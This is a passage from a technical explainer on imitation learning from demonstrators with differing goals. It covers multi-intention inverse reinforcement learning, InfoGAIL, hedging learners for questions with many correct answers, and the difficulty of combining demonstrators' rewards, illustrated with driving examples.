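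Selecting for variety can backfire too. Xu and colleagues adapted a score from *Geometric Entropy* (2026) that favours demonstrations with unusual path shapes. That paper warns that too much variety of this kind makes the right action ambiguous. Keeping the top-scoring quarter of demonstrations lowered success on the peg task to 41.7 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent for a random quarter. Of the 75 demonstrations kept, 51 came from the least skilled operators and only two from the most skilled.

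Filtering by success is safe in the spoon task because every strategy ends with the spoon in the rack. It does more harm when the discarded strategy serves another purpose. Suppose 3 of 100 drives take the bridge instead of the level crossing. The clone will probably drive that route badly because it has so few examples, and a filter based on its failures may remove the only drives that show what to do when the crossing is closed. If drivers have different destinations, the filter must also specify which destination counts as success.

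*Imitation-guided Multimodal Policy Generation from Behaviourally Diverse Demonstrations* (2023) uses demonstrators with different hidden preferences to define a range of behaviours, then learns policies across that range by reinforcement learning. A user can later search the range for a policy that meets a new constraint. MA-BC also keeps every demonstrator's behaviour, and needs no practice in the environment, but it offers only the policies that somebody demonstrated, so a passenger who wants balanced driving still has to choose between the fast clone and the cautious one.

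## Learning what the demonstrators value instead of copying them

To produce balanced driving that nobody demonstrated, a program has to learn what the drivers were trying to achieve. It then only has to produce one action that serves those goals well, whereas cloning is meant to reproduce the drivers' distribution of actions.

Acting correctly can be much easier than matching the demonstrator's distribution of actions. Suppose a road has 200 obstacles, all safe to pass on either side, and a driver chose a side for each one by tossing a coin, and always keeps to it. A log of 100 frames, each from a random obstacle, covers at most half of the obstacles. A program needs no data to get past them all, since it can always pass on the right, but to reproduce the driver's habits it must guess the side for the 100 or more missing obstacles, and will get about half of those wrong. Joshi, Li and colleagues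 (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove a general version, in which every action is correct but no number of demonstrations is enough to guarantee a close match to the demonstrator.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that explains the demonstrators' behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) write the reward as a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a). For a car, the features φ might be its speed and whether it has hit anything, and the weights θ determine how much each one matters.

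For any candidate θ, a planning program computes Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting nearly optimally afterwards. The method assumes that the demonstrator usually picks actions with a high Q:

π_θ(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

where a larger β means fewer poor choices. It then adjusts θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. This is still log-loss, but the policy now has to be one that some reward would explain.

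In one example, a demonstrator crosses a small grid by a shortest path that misses all the puddles. Many other shortest paths go through puddles, so the observed path is most probable if puddles carry a penalty, and the fitted reward includes that penalty. The demonstrator may have missed the puddles by luck. But a reward can guide behaviour in places the demonstrator never visited, such as a new grid with the puddles elsewhere.

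### One reward for each intention

Fitting one reward to drivers with different aims would blend them, so Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assume K intentions, each with its own weights θⱼ and its own share ρⱼ of the runs. Nobody has labelled the runs. The algorithm starts with random values and alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability that run i came from intention j,

zᵢⱼ ∝ ρⱼ Π π_θⱼ(a | s),

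where the product covers every state–action pair in the run. It then sets each ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over the runs, and refits each θⱼ with run i counted in proportion to zᵢⱼ.

Suppose the current reward for hurried drivers gives hurrying a probability of 0.9 at each of the five places, while the reward for cautious drivers gives it 0.2. A trip that hurries at four places and holds back at one has probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066 under the hurried reward and 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0013 under the cautious one. If the two intentions are equally common, the trip is 98 per cent likely to be a hurried one. A single slip is therefore unlikely to get this trip misclassified, whereas it could merge two demonstrators in the graph method described earlier.

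Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested this on 12 runs through a grid with puddles, five by a demonstrator who avoided the puddles and seven by one who ignored them. With K set to 5, the algorithm returned two distinct policies and three copies, so setting K too high did no harm in this small case.

Another experiment used a simulated motorway on which a person imitated four kinds of driver. One avoided both collisions and the verge, one avoided only collisions, and the other two hit every car they could. The program was then shown a new drive and scored on how much reward it earned by that driver's standard. Grouping the earlier drives by intention worked better than pooling them all or learning from the new drive alone.

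To act for a new driver, the program multiplies each group's reward by the probability that the driver belongs to that group, then plans to maximise the sum. This is safer than averaging actions, which could steer the car into the wall between two turnings. If there is a 0.6 probability that the driver wants to go home and a 0.4 probability that they want to go to work, and the right destination is worth 1, the combined reward is 0.6 for home, 0.4 for work and 0 for the wall.

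Later methods relax some of the assumptions. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a statistical model that doesn't fix the number of rewards in advance. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets the intention change from step to step, so it could model a driver who stops hurrying once the children are in the car. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) separates constraints that all the demonstrators respect, such as stopping at red lights, from the weights they give to different objectives, which vary between demonstrators.

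*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first groups runs by how similar the behaviour looks, then fits a reward to each group separately. An engineer can then check the groups before fitting any rewards, and add a new kind of behaviour without retraining everything. In the paper's experiments, this produced better groups and better rewards than Ess-InfoGAIL, a method that learns both at once. But similarity in behaviour doesn't always match similarity in values. Drivers who want the same thing may end up in two groups with two rewards because some pass the fallen branch on the left and others on the right.

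### Adversarial imitation with a latent code

GAIL, the adversarial method mentioned earlier, does not infer an explicit reward. It trains a classifier, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the demonstrators' state–action pairs from the policy's. The policy trains in a simulator and scores higher when the discriminator classifies its pairs as a demonstrator's.

Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, extended this to demonstrators with several ways of acting. At the start of each practice run, the program draws a code c, such as 1 or 2, and gives it to the policy for the whole run. Another network, Q, tries to guess the code from the policy's state–action pairs, and the policy earns a bonus when the guess is good:

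L = E[ln Q(c | s, a)] + H(c).

With two equally likely codes, H(c) is 0.69. The bonus ranges from zero, when the policy ignores its code and Q can do no better than give each code a probability of ½, to 0.69, when Q can always identify the code from the behaviour. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) uses a very similar objective.

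Li and colleagues recorded 80 short drives in a driving simulator, in which a person overtook another car on the left or the right. After training, the policy overtook on the left when given one code and on the right when given the other. The guessing network, trained without labels, assigned 81.9 per cent of the person's state–action pairs to the correct side. The figure was 55.4 per cent for k-means clustering and 90.8 per cent for a network trained with labels.

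The policy trained by GAIL without the bonus overtook on the right, then swung suddenly to the left after passing. The discriminator scored each state–action pair separately, so the policy could look like a demonstrator in most frames while making a manoeuvre that no demonstrator had made. Pooled cloning mixes goals within a run for the same reason.

Learning a reward this way does not by itself make a policy better than its demonstrators. A separate test without codes measured the average distance driven before a collision, which was 702 for cloning, 1,124 for the adversarial method and 1,204 for the human driver. The adversarial method beat the human driver only after the researchers added their own reward for driving fast, which raised its average to 1,227.

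### What these methods need besides the log

Cloning needs only the log. The 2011 algorithm also needs useful features, a value for K, and the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action and is required to compute Q. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) includes a version for unknown transitions. InfoGAIL replaces the transition function with practice, which is easy in a simulator but dangerous on a road. It also assumes that the engineer knows how many codes there are and how common each one is.

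Much of this difficulty disappears for language models. A model writes an answer by adding each new word to the text so far, so the transitions are known exactly. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a whole answer as a single action, and only what makes an answer good remains to be learned.

### Questions with many correct answers

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by minimising log-loss on questions paired with human-written answers. A mathematics question may have millions of correct answers that differ in method or wording, but the user needs only one.

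Joshi and colleagues assume that an unknown rule r(x, y) determines whether answer y to question x is correct, and that every demonstrated answer is correct. They require the rule to belong to a limited set R, but place no limit on how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. The log-loss guarantees described earlier instead require the demonstrator's policy to belong to a limited set of candidates.

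When demonstrators are always correct, this is the weaker assumption, because many policies are compatible with a single rule. If a rule accepts ten answers to each of 100 questions, about 10³⁰¹ policies satisfy it by choosing evenly among some or all of the accepted answers to each question.

Maximum likelihood can fail under this assumption. For example, suppose a question has 20 possible answers and there are two candidate rules. The narrow rule accepts answer A and nine others. The broad rule, which is the true one, accepts A and the remaining ten. The demonstrator always gives answer A.

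Suppose the engineer turns each rule into a policy that picks uniformly at random among the answers the rule accepts, then keeps the policy that makes the data more probable. After m demonstrations, the likelihood is (1/10)ᵐ under the narrow rule and (1/11)ᵐ under the broad one. The engineer therefore always keeps the narrow rule's policy, whose likelihood is nearly 14,000 times higher after 100 demonstrations. Only one of its ten answers, A, is correct, so the policy is right 10 per cent of the time, although the demonstrator was right every time.

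The failure comes from assuming that demonstrators choose evenly among the correct answers, which gives a rule that accepts fewer answers a higher likelihood on every demonstration it accepts. A policy that could learn to always say A would do perfectly here. But allowing every distribution over correct answers causes another failure. The policy fitted by maximum likelihood then memorises the answers in the data, and on a new question it may follow any rule that the data haven't contradicted. If one rule accepts only "no" and another accepts both "yes" and "no", seeing "no" a thousand times rules out neither, and the fitted policy may say "yes" to every new question.

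A fine-tuned language model differs from both of these idealised learners because its network carries patterns from one question to another. The examples prove that a learner can fit correct answers well and still give wrong ones, but they provide little evidence of how often real models fail this way.

### A learner that hedges between rules

Joshi and colleagues' learner starts by giving every rule in R a weight of 1. For each question, it adds up the weights of the rules that accept each possible answer and outputs the answer with the highest total. It then receives the demonstrator's answer and updates the weights.

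| Rule accepts the demonstrator's answer | Rule accepts the learner's answer | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| Yes | No | Doubled |

Nobody tells the learner whether its answer was correct, so it doubles the weight of a rule that its answer would have violated, in case that rule is the true one.

The total weight never rises. The learner's answer had the highest total, so the rules that accept only the demonstrator's answer weigh no more than the rules that accept only the learner's. The update doubles the former and removes the latter. Meanwhile, the true rule's weight doubles every time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2ᴹ, and it can't exceed the starting total |R|, so

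M ≤ log₂ |R|.

With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, regardless of how many questions it faces or how many correct answers each one has. A simple majority vote among the surviving rules can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|. In the example with 20 answers, the hedging learner answers A from the start because it is correct under both rules.

To turn this into a policy for new questions, the engineer runs the learner once through m demonstrations and saves its weights at each step. For a new question, the policy picks one saved set at random and answers with it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most

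(16 ln |R| + 12 ln(2/δ)) / m.

For a million rules and δ = 0.05, reaching an error rate of 5 per cent takes about 5,300 demonstrations, and reaching 1 per cent takes five times as many. If the demonstrators make mistakes, the aim becomes doing nearly as well as they do, and the number of demonstrations may grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall.

The learner never has to identify the true rule. A rule that accepts every answer is consistent with any set of correct demonstrations, so the data often can't show which rule is true.

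The learner requires too much computation to be practical because it stores a weight for every rule, and a network with only ten 32-bit parameters can express up to 2³²⁰ rules. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a practical approximation would beat log-loss in fine-tuning language models.

### Giving several answers

Programs that write text or code can offer several candidates and let the user keep the best. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, compare the best of k responses with the demonstrator's single response. Their main theorem, from September 2026, says that for any k of at least 2 and any demonstrator, however poor, the shortfall is at most

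3 ln |R| / (m ln k) + (3 ln(1/δ) + 1) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of demonstrations therefore grows only with 1/ε, while a learner that gives one response can need a number that grows with 1/ε². For a million rules, δ = 0.05 and a shortfall of 5 percentage points, two responses require about 1,400 demonstrations and ten require about 560.

If there are two possible answers and the demonstrator picks the correct one 52 per cent of the time, a learner allowed one response needs a few thousand demonstrations to identify the more common answer reliably. A learner allowed two responses needs no demonstrations because it can give both answers.

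Chakraborty and Ma also consider a single policy that must do well by every standard in R at once. The growth with 1/ε remains under this stricter requirement, but the saving from raising k beyond 2 can disappear.

Offering several answers works for a route planner, which can show a passenger the way home and the way to work, but not for a system that steers the car, which must pick one action at a time. The theorem also assumes that whoever chooses among the responses recognises the best one.

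### Which standards demonstrations can teach

A finite list of rules is a convenient simplification. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues asked in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (November 2026) which families of rules, including infinite ones, a program can learn at all when each question has at most ℓ correct answers. They compare a learner that sees one correct answer per question with a learner that sees all of them.

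Demonstrations can fail to teach a learner what it would learn from seeing every acceptable choice just once. Suppose a navigation program has three routes to choose from on every trip. Under all but one of the candidate rules, route 1 is always acceptable, along with either route 2 or route 3 depending on the trip. Under the remaining rule, routes 2 and 3 are always acceptable and route 1 never is. A learner that sees all the acceptable routes for one trip can tell which kind of rule applies, and can then be correct on every later trip by always choosing route 1 under the first kind or route 2 under the second. But if the demonstrator never takes route 1, the learner can't tell which kind applies, because the same drives are possible under both.

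Up to ℓ + 1 rules from the family can be combined into a new rule that accepts only the answers they all accept. The paper's main theorem is that a program can learn the original family from demonstrations if and only if it can learn the family of these combined rules from full sets.

One direction of the proof uses answers that several rules all accept. These answers are valid demonstrations for each of those rules, so a learner that sees only them can't tell which rule is true. To succeed, it has to find answers that satisfy nearly all of the rules at once. Combining more than ℓ + 1 rules adds nothing, because if no answer belongs to every set in a collection of sets of at most ℓ answers, then some ℓ + 1 or fewer of those sets already have no answer that belongs to all of them.

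Even when learning from demonstrations is possible, it can take many of them. In the worst case, the number required grows as 1/ε^ℓ, where ε is the error rate and ℓ is the number of correct answers per question, while learning from full sets of correct answers requires roughly 1/ε examples. With three correct answers per question, halving the error rate can take eight times as many demonstrations. This doesn't contradict the more favourable rate of Joshi and colleagues, since the families of rules that produce the worst case are infinite.

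### When the demonstrators have different standards

Nearly all of these guarantees use a single standard of success. Suppose an engineer gives the hedging learner the log from the junction, where half the drivers turn each way. The rules "only left is correct" and "only right is correct" each lose all their weight the first time a driver turns the other way. The remaining rule accepts both turns, so the learner may send every passenger the same way. Including the destination in the question solves this, as it does for cloning.

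The version for imperfect demonstrators keeps both rules, but its guarantee is weak. For a passenger going home, the drivers in the log are right half the time, so a learner that is also right half the time meets the guarantee.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that when demonstrators have different standards, their demonstrations can also fail to show which answer would satisfy most people. Suppose two thirds of passengers accept routes 1 and 2, and one third accept only route 3. If each passenger demonstrates an acceptable route at random, all three routes appear equally often. The same would happen if the larger group accepted routes 1 and 3, or routes 2 and 3, and the rest accepted only the remaining route. The best choice satisfies two thirds of passengers, but a program that learns only from the demonstrations can't determine which route to avoid, and in the worst of the three cases it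 satisfies at most five ninths.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that where people disagree, a language model should give a fuller answer that reflects the uncertainty instead of copying the population's mix of answers. A car at a junction can't do this, because it has to turn one way or the other.

Fitting a separate reward to each group keeps their standards separate, but somebody still has to choose one reward or decide how to combine them. Combining them is hard because many rewards explain the same behaviour. In the earlier example, one demonstrator always chose action 1 and the other always chose action 2. Each earned 1 on a single objective, although action 3 would have earned 5/6 on both. Their choices could be explained by weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which would mean that each cares about only one objective. Adding those two rewards makes action 3 the best choice. Weights of (1, −2)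 and (−2, 1) explain the choices equally well, but would mean that each dislikes what the other wants, and adding these rewards makes action 3 the worst choice.

Maximum likelihood favours the second explanation because it leaves a wider gap between the action each demonstrator took and the compromise that neither took. The algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues could arrive at this explanation, since their features come with both signs. An engineer who knows that both objectives are worth having can rule it out by forbidding negative weights, but she can't learn from the log that both are worth having.

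The scale of each reward also matters. With weights (a, 0) and (0, b), the sum favours the compromise unless one weight is more than five times the other. In the formula for π_θ, larger weights mean more consistent choices, so the fit gives larger weights to a demonstrator who rarely makes mistakes. The sum would then favour a steady driver over an erratic one, even though consistency doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to either.

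*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with the whole set of rewards compatible with several imperfect demonstrators, instead of picking the most likely one. This reflects more accurately what the data can establish. But if the compromise is the best action under some of those rewards and the worst under others, an engineer still needs a reason from outside the data to choose or reject it.
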